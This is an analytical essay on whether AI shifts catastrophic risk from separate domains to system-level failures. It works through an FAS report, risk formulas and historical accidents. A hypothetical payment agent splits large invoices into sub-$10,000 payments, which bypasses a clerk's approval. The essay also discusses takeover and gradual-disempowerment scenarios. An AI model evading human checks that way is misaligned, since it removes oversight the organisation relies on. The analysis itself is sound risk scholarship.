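# System-level risk in advanced AI: how failures arise between systems and institutions

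## The claim and its background

System-level risk is the possibility of harm that arises from how technologies, people and organisations interact, and that testing each of them alone would not reveal. The idea is older than artificial intelligence (AI), but it has become pressing for governments because general-purpose AI systems are now used in biological research, cyber operations, military planning and many other areas where a mistake can do serious harm. Governments have mostly handled catastrophic hazards one at a time, with a treaty or an agency for each. If AI failures tend to arise between the areas these treaties and agencies cover, an agency could do its own job well and still miss them.

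The most direct statement of this view is in the conclusion of the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which describes a shift "from domain-specific risk to system-level risk". A domain here is a field of hazard with its own experts, rules and institutions, such as biosecurity or nuclear weapons. After the shift, the federation argues, failures are "less likely to be discrete and attributable" and more likely to come from interactions among systems, institutions and actors. It adds that capabilities in one domain can amplify a vulnerability in another, that a system that performs well alone may behave unpredictably inside a larger process, and that a decision made under time pressure may spread before anyone can properly assess or reverse it.

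The Federation of American Scientists (2026) presented *Converging Risks* on 20 May 2026, at the end of an 18-month project. The federation is a think tank in Washington, founded in November 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs. It wrote the report with money from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The project held six roundtables, on nuclear command and control, biosecurity, cybersecurity, military uses, much more capable future AI, and the links between these topics. More than 300 people from government, universities, AI companies, charities and civil society attended its workshops. The organisers did not seek consensus and state that the views are the authors' own, so attendance does not imply endorsement of the report.

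The claim is therefore a synthesis of expert judgement, and it calls for some caution because of how the project began. The Federation of American Scientists launched it because it thought nuclear, biological, cyber and AI specialists were working too separately, and a finding that risk now crosses their boundaries is quite close to that premise. The conclusion also supports the claim with only three general observations: AI systems are less reliable in real settings than in demonstrations, they handle one task well and fail at a similar one, and they are hard to evaluate because their behaviour changes with context. These are good reasons to think AI is hard to predict, but they don't show that failures have become harder to locate or trace. Showing that would require comparing actual failures.

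### The older arrangement

According to the Federation of American Scientists, policymakers thought of global risk for about seventy years as a set of distinct dangers: nuclear weapons, biological and chemical agents, and large-scale war. Specialised institutions and treaties developed around these dangers. The Federation cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Arms control, deterrence and verification contained nuclear risk, while public health systems, biosecurity norms and international coordination dealt with biological risk.

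The central task was to prevent deliberate misuse or catastrophic failure in systems that were "comparatively well-characterized and physically bounded". A hazard is well characterised when specialists know what it does and how it goes wrong. It is physically bounded, roughly, when it is kept in a particular place, such as a warhead in a silo, nerve agent in a depot or a virus in a laboratory freezer. Inspectors can visit these places and count what is there.

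Some older hazards fit that description less well than others, so their contrast with newer ones is a matter of degree. A virus is no longer bounded once it leaves the freezer. The federation grants that cyber risk was always more diffuse, though it thinks some separation remained between the systems, the actors and the people who responded.

### Risk as a product of three terms

To explain what AI changes, the Federation of American Scientists borrows a formula from American security planning. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US disaster agency, presents it as a widely used approach:

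Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The research institute RAND gave each term an exact measure in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). Threat is the probability that a particular kind of attack on a particular target happens in a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage if it happens. Consequence is the expected damage from an attack that does damage. The product of the three is the expected loss.

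The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) divides the risk of a river flood, a plainer example than terrorism, into the same three parts. The threat is the water coming down the river, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails to hold it, and the consequence is the loss of property on the flood plain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of water high enough to test the levee and a 1 in 10 chance that the levee then fails, destroying $500 million of property. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $500,000 a year.

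People can also reduce each term. A reservoir upstream lowers the first term, a stronger levee lowers the second, and moving houses to higher ground lowers the third. RAND made the same point about terrorism, where intelligence work reduces the threat, better-protected targets reduce the vulnerability, and emergency preparation reduces the consequence. The Federation of American Scientists treats the formula as a rule of thumb rather than a literal equation because the terms can influence one another.

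### Why AI might break the arrangement

Flood risk is manageable partly because engineers can strengthen a levee without worrying that the river will change in response. The Federation of American Scientists gives three reasons why AI risk is harder to manage.

One is that AI acts on all three terms at once. It can make attackers more capable and let less skilled people attempt what only experts could do before. It can make the systems under attack more complicated and opaque, so weaknesses go unnoticed. And it can shorten the time available to respond, which makes the damage worse. In the flood example, doubling each of the three numbers would raise the expected loss eightfold, to $4 million a year, but a specialist who watched only the river or only the levee would see a doubling.

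Another reason is that capabilities move between domains, while organisations connect systems they used to keep separate. The federation describes how a cyber intrusion into an energy network could cut the power to a military's AI-supported surveillance. When a weakness in one field can cause a failure in another, it is hard to estimate threat, vulnerability and consequence separately, or to leave each to its own department.

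Finally, AI speeds events up and helps them spread. AI-based sensors, autonomous machines and decision-support software leave people less time to interpret a warning, argue about it and respond. Effects can also spread between areas that used to be only loosely connected. The federation worries about this most in military command, cyber operations and critical infrastructure.

If they are right, all three reasons make AI risk larger, faster and harder to estimate, but they do not by themselves make failures less discrete or less attributable. One of the federation's own examples, NotPetya, shows that a fast and enormous failure can still have a clear beginning. It was a single malicious program, released in 2017, that spread automatically far beyond its original target and did damage estimated at over $10 billion.

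The Federation of American Scientists gives three reasons why larger risks may also become "difficult to attribute to any single component or actor". First, combinations of models, other software and human operators can produce outcomes that nobody programmed. Second, even the developers of many AI systems cannot fully explain how an output came about. Third, when many AI systems operate side by side, they can affect one another without central coordination and without any person seeing the whole.

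The argument depends mostly on this step. The federation introduces it while discussing the view that AI systems may come to act with little human oversight, but holds that existing systems already show early forms of the problem. It points to automated trading programs whose interactions can produce rapid swings in a market. The argument also does not require superhuman AI. Much of it concerns a powerful but ordinary technology used by institutions that make mistakes, so it can be tested now.

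### Models, agents and the workflows around them

Some terms are necessary for that testing, and a made-up company that uses AI to pay its suppliers can illustrate them.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It turns an input, such as a scanned invoice, into an output, such as the supplier's name and the sum due. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that many organisations adapt for different uses, so a company's accounts department, a bank and a laboratory may all use versions of the same one. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or payments. In the accounts department, an agent compares each invoice with the original order, emails the supplier if something doesn't match, and releases the payment.

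The workflow is the whole sequence of people, software and checks through which the company pays its bills. It includes the model, the agent, the clerk who approves any payment above $10,000 and the bank's software at the end of the sequence. A component is any part that someone can test alone, whether a program, a person in a role or an entire organisation, so the clerk and the bank are components too. The Federation of American Scientists argues that it often makes sense to study people and AI together, because what a model does in practice depends on who uses it, how far they trust it and who oversees them.

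Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that their designers and operators did not foresee. Suppose the bank's software rejects payments with long reference numbers, and large invoices have long ones because they cover many orders. The agent splits each large invoice into several small payments with short reference numbers so that they go through. Every payment is now below $10,000, so the clerk never sees it. The length limit has disabled a human check without anyone at the company or the bank deciding to do so.

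Tight coupling is a lack of slack between steps, so that a failure in one step reaches the next before anyone can intervene. If the company sends payments within seconds, a wrong payment is gone by the time someone notices. If it holds all payments overnight, the same mistake may cost nothing, because a person can check the list in the morning. The two concepts come from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents are a normal feature of systems with both properties.

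### Five theses

The claim that AI moves risk from domains to systems bundles together several statements, and different evidence would bear on each:

1. AI failures are less discrete. They less often have an identifiable time, place and failed component.
2. AI failures are less attributable. Investigators can less often establish the cause, and the party answerable for it, after the fact.
3. Components that work well alone go wrong once an organisation combines them.
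4. Domains amplify one another, so that an AI capability developed or used in one makes a weakness in another do more harm.
5. All this is new compared with earlier technology.

They also call for different remedies. If attribution is the main trouble, better records and clearer liability rules might help a lot, but those measures would do little to stop sound parts from failing in combination. Preventing that requires someone to test the whole workflow. Amplification between domains is more a problem for agencies that don't talk to each other. And if none of this is new, engineers have decades of practice to draw on.

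A failure can be "discrete" or "attributable" without being both. If an intruder uses a stolen password to shut down a power station, investigators may never learn who did it, even though the time, the place and the failed component are clear. A lender's model, by contrast, might slowly go out of date and turn down slightly too many applicants for several years. That failure has no particular date, but the lender's records could still show exactly what went wrong, and the lender would be accountable for it.

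The split payments show how components can fail together even when none of them is broken. The agent completed its task, the clerk checked everything that arrived on the desk, and the bank's software applied its own rules, so the failure is not fully discrete. It is still easy to attribute, because the payment log would show the splitting and the company that assembled the workflow is responsible for it. Whether AI failures in general are becoming less discrete depends on how common such cases are, not just on whether they can happen.

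Amplification between domains does not require any of this. If a group used AI software to help design a pathogen and then released it, a computing capability would have made a biological weakness far more dangerous. The attack could still have a date, a place and a known culprit, and the software might have worked as its makers intended. The invoice problem involves no such amplification, because it stays within a single accounts department.

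The novelty thesis is the only one of the five that depends on another, because at least one of the other four must be true before there is anything to call new. Even if all four are true, the novelty thesis fails if power grids, financial markets and older software already broke down in the same ways. In its conclusion, the Federation of American Scientists calls AI the first technology to reshape global risk across domains, at speed and inside systems that were already complex, but elsewhere it writes that AI is "not currently creating entirely new categories of harm". It also compares AI with the internet, which likewise changed communication, commerce and security faster than governments could adapt. A staff member who looked back on the project for the Federation also described AI as changing the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks.

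These statements are compatible if AI failures are new in how they arise and not in the harm they do. The choice of comparison still matters. AI failures may well be harder to pin down than a warhead accident or a chemical depot leak, the hazards that the older treaties covered. It is much less obvious that they are harder to pin down than a regional blackout or a stock market crash.

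## What makes a failure discrete, and what makes it system-level

A discrete failure has an identifiable time, place and failed component. The place can be a building, a network or a single computer, as long as investigators could go there and find the fault. Recognising these three features is the first step in judging whether AI failures are less discrete than blackouts or market crashes.

A burst tyre has all three marks, but a failure can lack any one of them and still have the other two. The lender's outdated model runs on a known server and is clearly the faulty part, but its failure has no date. If a developer releases a model that anyone can download and it turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the release has a date and the model is clearly the faulty part. But the fault is wherever someone is running a copy, and nobody keeps a list of the copies. Kilian (2024) notes in *Beyond Accidents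 and Misuse* that developers have few ways to update or withdraw such a model. Investigators can time the stock market's Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 to the second and name the markets, but they have trouble finding a program that malfunctioned.

A system-level failure comes from interactions that testing components individually would not reveal, so the term mostly concerns the third mark. A failure can take years and still come from one ordinary faulty part, while a system-level failure can be over in half an hour. If AI failures turned out slower or more spread out than older ones, they would be less discrete but not necessarily system-level.

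### Terms that sound alike

A common-cause failure is easy to confuse with a system-level failure. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once from a shared cause, without one failure causing another. Suppose three hospitals own the same type of backup generator, and a design flaw stops all three on the same freezing night. Testing one generator in the cold would have revealed the flaw, so the failure isn't system-level, however many patients it harms.

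A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes the next. For example, one hospital loses power and sends its patients to a second, which runs out of beds and sends them to a third. The term describes only how harm spreads. A cascade can start with a single broken part, such as a generator, or with no broken part at all.

Structural risk is a broader idea that covers how AI and its social and political surroundings shape each other through incentives, imbalances of power and chain reactions. Kilian takes the term from AI governance researchers, including Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who wrote about it in 2019. He sorts structural risks by where they start. Some start in society, as when competition pushes a company to release a model before testing it properly. Others start with the technology, as when the software that selects posts on social media shifts what people believe. The rest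 are feedback loops in which social and technological problems keep making each other worse.

Kilian contrasts structural risk with accidents and misuse, but the same event can involve both structural risk and an accident. If a company rushes to release a model and the model then breaks down, the failure is discrete even though the pressure to release was structural. Kilian reports that some researchers think most AI risks are structural. If they are right, the term helps explain why the company rushed, but it can't distinguish one type of failure from another.

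Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates some of these properties. One is whether the harm involves a single AI agent or several whose interactions can't be traced to any one of them. Another is whether the path to harm is linear, or whether feedback and cascades make the result far larger than its cause. The size of a disaster doesn't reveal how it came about. For example, Chin classes an attacker's use of AI to build a biological weapon as single-agent and linear, even though it could kill huge numbers of people.

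The size of a failure is central to systemic risk, a term from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, cite a common definition by the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott, who describe it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz later described it as the probability that one event sets off losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Under both definitions, the trouble can start with a single part, such as one badly run bank.

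Systemic risk and system-level failure can therefore occur separately. The split invoices in the accounts department were a system-level failure, but they threatened nobody outside the company. The reverse happened when Grok, a chatbot, produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X. Hacker and his co-authors call this a nearly perfect example of the systemic risk that comes from joining a model to a platform. The platform spread the images widely, but one faulty part is enough to explain the harm, because a model that refused the requests would have prevented it.

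### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that others build on the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

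Which risks the Act covers depends largely on how the word "specific" is read. If it meant that only the most advanced models pose the risk, the Act would exclude cyberattacks and disinformation, because older models can also assist with them. If it meant only that the most advanced models have the relevant ability, almost anything a model does could count, even writing text. Hacker and colleagues would like a broad reading, but they conclude that the law supports an intermediate one, under which the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than less advanced models do.

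They regard this as a conceptual error. A modest model built into critical infrastructure could do widespread harm and still fall outside the definition. A model could also lose its status when better ones overtake it, although people use it exactly as before. Their broadest objection is that research on finance has spent decades on interactions between institutions, while the Act looks at the properties of single models. They propose four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

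- one model that a great many organisations use
- several models that fail together
- a model built into a large platform
- a model built into an institution such as a police force or a bank

The Act's approach works well only for the first of these. If a dozen mediocre trading agents together destabilised a market, the result would not be a systemic risk in the Act's sense, because none of the agents would have high-impact capabilities.

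There is a reasonable case for concentrating on the largest models, because this spares small companies, sets a clear threshold and directs regulators towards the likeliest sources of trouble. Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons for limiting who has legal duties, but they object to putting the limit into the definition of the risk, because the law then implies that other models cannot cause it. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by using reach as its test. It covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however old their technology is.

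Other writers use "systemic risk" to mean nearly the opposite. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls risks systemic when they emerge from AI's place in society and don't require any single AI system to behave badly. A regulator and a safety researcher could therefore agree that systemic risk is growing but mean quite different things by it.

### The replacement test

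A simple test can help tell discrete failures from system-level ones. If replacing or repairing a single component would probably have prevented the harm, the failure is discrete. If the harm would still have been likely whichever component was replaced or repaired, the failure is system-level.

For the test to work properly, "repair" has to mean making a part do what it was meant to do, because almost any failure is preventable if people may redesign the parts. A clerk who added up all the payments to each supplier would have caught the split invoices, but nobody had asked the clerk to do so. Another clerk with the same instructions would have missed them too, so the failure counts as system-level.

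Identical copies should count as one component. Otherwise the three hospitals would wrongly pass the test, since replacing one generator leaves the other two hospitals without power. Unrelated faults can cause the same error. If two rotten levees protect a valley and the river breaks through both, repairing one would not have kept the valley dry, but the flood still resulted from two discrete failures. An investigator should therefore consider whether repairing all the faulty parts together would have prevented the harm before blaming their interaction.

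### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. More than 8 million Windows computers began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare among the affected services.

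CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. Part of the company's software runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.

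Nobody noticed the error for months because the tests and the first real updates used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read that input. One of the July updates checked the 21st input for a particular value. The software tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed the computer.

By this test, the CrowdStrike outage was a discrete failure. CrowdStrike blames a "confluence" of issues, but an ordinary repair in any one of several places would have prevented the outage. If the code had supplied 21 inputs, the update would have worked. If the software had checked the length of the list before reading from it, the computers would not have crashed. The tool that vetted updates also wrongly assumed 21 inputs, and a correct version would have blocked this one. Testing one component alone could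 have revealed the missing length check, because a list one item too short was enough to crash the software.

The outage was worldwide partly because CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. A staged release would still have contained the fault, but only a few machines would have received it at first. The company has since introduced staged releases.

This also shows a weakness of the test, which is that its answer depends on how an investigator describes the harm. The faulty code explains the outage of 19 July. But if the investigator describes the harm as a worldwide outage that some security update would eventually cause, replacing CrowdStrike's code with a competitor's might only postpone it, since the competitor could make a similar mistake and reach just as many computers.

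### The Flash Crash, May 2010

The Flash Crash is a better candidate for a system-level failure. At about 2.40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, US stock market indices suddenly fell by 9%, wiping out more than a trillion dollars within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and their staffs released their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

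The regulators traced the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index, to protect against losses on shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor chose a program that fed orders to the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Such a rule can fail because high volume doesn't necessarily mean there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators as saying that in about 15 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that trading alone would call for selling another 2,430 contracts,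 more than ten times the firms' net purchases.

None of the programs seems to have malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual trades from that day and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, stated that its safeguards had operated as designed. Replacing any one high-frequency trader with another firm of the same type would probably not have stopped these traders from passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Another selling program with the same instruction would have sold just as fast. The crash was therefore a system-level failure by the replacement test.

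The selling program makes this less certain. Many people would regard an instruction to sell regardless of price as a fault in itself, and correcting it might have prevented the crash. CME Group disputed the regulators' emphasis on this one seller, pointing out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running. But the exchange has an interest in defending its market, and the second figure proves little because the program was instructed to sell at 9% of volume and would have stayed near that share however much damage it did.

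Whether the program was faulty depends on what it was meant to do. It worked if the investor wanted to be rid of the contracts within minutes at any price, but it needed repair if the investor wanted to sell at a reasonable price. Similar doubts are likely to be common with general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down in advance everything such a model should and shouldn't do. Without some agreement about the model's job, investigators can't tell whether a change to it is a repair or a redesign.

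### A borderline case: predictive policing

Some failures are hard to classify as discrete or system-level even when everyone agrees what each part is for. Hacker and colleagues mention software that helps police forces decide where to send officers, which can carry old biases into new decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police used to patrol the north more heavily, so 60 of every 100 recorded crimes come from there. A program trained on these records sends 60% of patrols north. With more officers there to notice crimes, 60% of the next year's records also come from the north, and the forecast looks exactly right. People in the north continue to face more police attention than people in the south.

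A better program would make the same forecast from the same records, and different officers would record the same crimes. But replacing the old records with unbiased ones would even out the patrols and end the harm. Whether the failure is system-level therefore depends on whether the records count as a component of the system or only as part of the world it operates in.

Even new records might not prevent the harm. If the program sends much more than a proportionate share of patrols to a slightly busier district, chance differences will be enough to create an imbalance, and each year's records will make it worse. Replacing the archive would then only delay the harm, and the failure would be system-level after all. To find out, somebody would have to measure how strongly the program reacts to small differences.

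### Harm without an event

The policing failure has no date, but it does involve a particular police force. Climate change lacks all three marks of a discrete failure, which are a specific time, a specific place and a failed component. No single power station causes it, and replacing any one with a wind farm would leave the warming almost unchanged. Some researchers think AI could also cause harm of this kind.

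*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses a comparison with climate change to distinguish two hypotheses about how AI might lead to human extinction or the permanent collapse of society. The decisive hypothesis is that this would happen through an abrupt, large-scale event. In the classic example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until a triggering event caused an irreversible collapse.

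In the decisive case, a single AI system starts the trouble, can affect almost every part of society, and becomes harder to stop with each step. In the accumulative case, many AI systems cause local problems that spread only to certain other parts of society. These problems aggravate one another and reduce society's ability to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Criminals have built networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

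In a society this fragile, preventing the final attack might only delay the collapse until the next shock, which is what the replacement test requires of a system-level failure. The story is an imperfect illustration, though, because the hypothesis is that a modest shock can destroy a weakened society, and an attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A collapse after an ordinary bank failure would show the effect of the accumulated damage more clearly.

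The accumulative hypothesis still ends with an event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that doesn't need one. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden leap in AI's abilities and without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
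2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
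5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

The second premise is easiest to see in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Businesses mostly serve people because people have money, which most of them get because businesses need their work.

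For the third premise, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. These governments depend less on their people and can more easily ignore them. If taxes on AI companies paid for most public spending, the same might happen in other states. The comparison gives the premise some support, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. Other restraints besides the need for people's taxes evidently help keep a government responsive, so the argument holds only if those also weaken over time.

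The fifth premise addresses the objection that governments would step in. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job. This solves an economic problem but makes a political one worse, because it leaves those people dependent on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes.

In gradual disempowerment, every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. If one company went back to employing people, its competitors could undercut it, and the loss would continue. If the premises are true, this would be a purely system-level failure, because there would be no faulty component to repair.

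### Testing and recovery

A common objection to such arguments is that nobody can test them. Kasirzadeh responds to the complaint that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because it encourages researchers to look for thresholds and early warning signs. That is a good reason to monitor society more closely, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the thresholds in time. She acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate the necessary models. For now the hypothesis is compatible with almost any history, because someone could attribute a society's collapse to accumulated harms and explain its survival by saying that too few had accumulated.

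Gradual disempowerment has a similar problem. Kulveit and his co-authors admit that researchers lack an outside reference point for measuring how well a whole society serves its people. They also warn that people might grow richer while losing influence, so prosperity would not count against the theory.

The individual premises are easier to test. The authors suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. The third premise would look weak if the labour share fell far below 60% and governments remained just as responsive to voters, and much stronger if governments that relied less on workers' taxes began to ignore those workers.

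Another objection is that societies recover between shocks. Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 points of resilience and loses 5 with each disruption. If it regains only 4 points before the next one, it will be down to 40 after 60 disruptions. A 40-point shock, which it would have survived at the start, will then destroy it. If it regains all 5 points each time, it can continue indefinitely.

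Many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, which is some reason for optimism, and Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly but weaker evidence that societies can't recover, since most economies were growing again within a year or two.

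Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse and portray people as onlookers. People often resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have more recently gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to provoke similar conflicts, which could slow it down, redirect it or turn violent.

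This criticism is fair about how little space the two papers give to politics, but it overstates what they leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest. They argue that AI would weaken these defences, because a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a government with automated surveillance and security forces has less to fear from a crowd. The machine-breakers are also a mixed precedent, since Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

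Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, or judging the odds only by the cases that turned out well. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Every recovery on record happened when rulers needed soldiers and employers needed workers, so the record is a poor guide to a world where they need neither.

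## Whether earlier technological failures were more discrete

The Federation of American Scientists contrasts AI with hazards that experts could trace to an identifiable source and reduce there. Many older failures fit this description, such as a boiler that bursts because one plate is too thin. But since the 1980s researchers have debated accidents that fit it poorly, involving reactors, spacecraft, warships and nuclear weapons, all older technologies whose dangers were supposedly well understood. If system-level failures were already happening in 1979 or 1999, modern AI did not introduce them.

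### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), the book behind the terms interactive complexity and tight coupling, sorts systems along both dimensions. On an assembly line the interactions are linear, so each station affects the next in an expected order and everyone can see which one has stopped. In a nuclear plant they are complex, because one pipe or power supply may serve several purposes and a fault can show up far from its source. Coupling can likewise be tight or loose, which yields four kinds of system:

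| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms, mines |

Perrow expected the worst trouble in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains his reasoning as a conflict over who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because a small mishap can grow into a disaster before people have time to confer, but complex systems need decisions by the people on the spot, who understand how the equipment really behaves. No organisation can fully do both, so some accidents are unavoidable, which is why Perrow called them "normal" even though he thought they were rare.

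His model case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979:

1. Workers were clearing a blocked filter when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the plant's turbine shut down automatically.
2. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left the valves on their pipes closed, and no water got through.
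3. Pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds.
4. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant poured out. A light on the control panel went off, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut. In fact the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open.
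5. A gauge showed the water level rising, because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water towards it. The operators had learned to fear overfilling, so they cut back the emergency water supply.
6. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before somebody closed a second valve behind the first. By then much of the core had lost its covering of water, and about half of it melted.

None of these faults was remarkable alone, and the operators' worst decision would have been sensible under the conditions that the gauge reading usually indicated. The accident was still a discrete failure by the replacement test, because the core would probably have survived if the relief valve had closed. Perrow's category is broader than system-level failure. He defined a system accident as an unanticipated interaction of several failures, which requires something to fail first.

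It is also debatable how unanticipated the accident was. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and they caught the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later argued that the accident was therefore an ordinary failure by management to pass on information.

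### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further than Perrow and argues that an accident can happen without any broken part. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, so a chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals is still unsafe if it poisons its neighbours.

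Their main example is Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft that disappeared on 3 December 1999. It was supposed to descend on its engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. As the legs unfolded, the sensors briefly gave the same signal as a landing would, and the software stored it. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engines would have shut down as soon as the software began using the sensor data, 40 metres up, and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

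Leveson and colleagues hold that the legs and the software both did what their requirements said. But JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission for NASA, states in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software did not behave as intended. The two accounts are compatible because the software followed the programmers' instructions but did not do what the mission intended. Dr. Dobb's explains that the mission required the software to ignore false signals, but the requirement didn't describe the ones from the legs, and the programmers failed to allow for them.

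This is the same ambiguity as with the selling program in the Flash Crash, but the case for a system-level failure is stronger here. A test of the legs alone would have shown a seemingly harmless flicker in the signal, and the software would have worked in any test that left the flicker out. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) notes that no test plan required engineers to check that such signals were harmless. The engineers also failed to repeat a full test of the legs after correcting some wiring.

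The loss was also hard to attribute. The lander sent no data during its descent, so although JPL had "little doubt" about the cause, it could not exclude others. The alternatives in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* include a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander. Two small probes that travelled with it also vanished, and the investigators found four plausible explanations for their loss but no probable one. This uncertainty was only partly due to complexity. The mission's planners had chosen not to have the lander transmit during its descent, and the review board's main recommendation for the next lander was to add those transmissions.

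Leveson and her co-authors treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers start with constraints, such as "the engines must not stop before the lander reaches the ground", and a person or a device has to enforce each one. Accidents often happen when that person or device has the wrong information about what is happening. The lander's software registered a landing that had not happened, and the operators at Three Mile Island believed that the reactor had too much water. The failures of control were similar, although a sticking valve played a part only at Three Mile Island.

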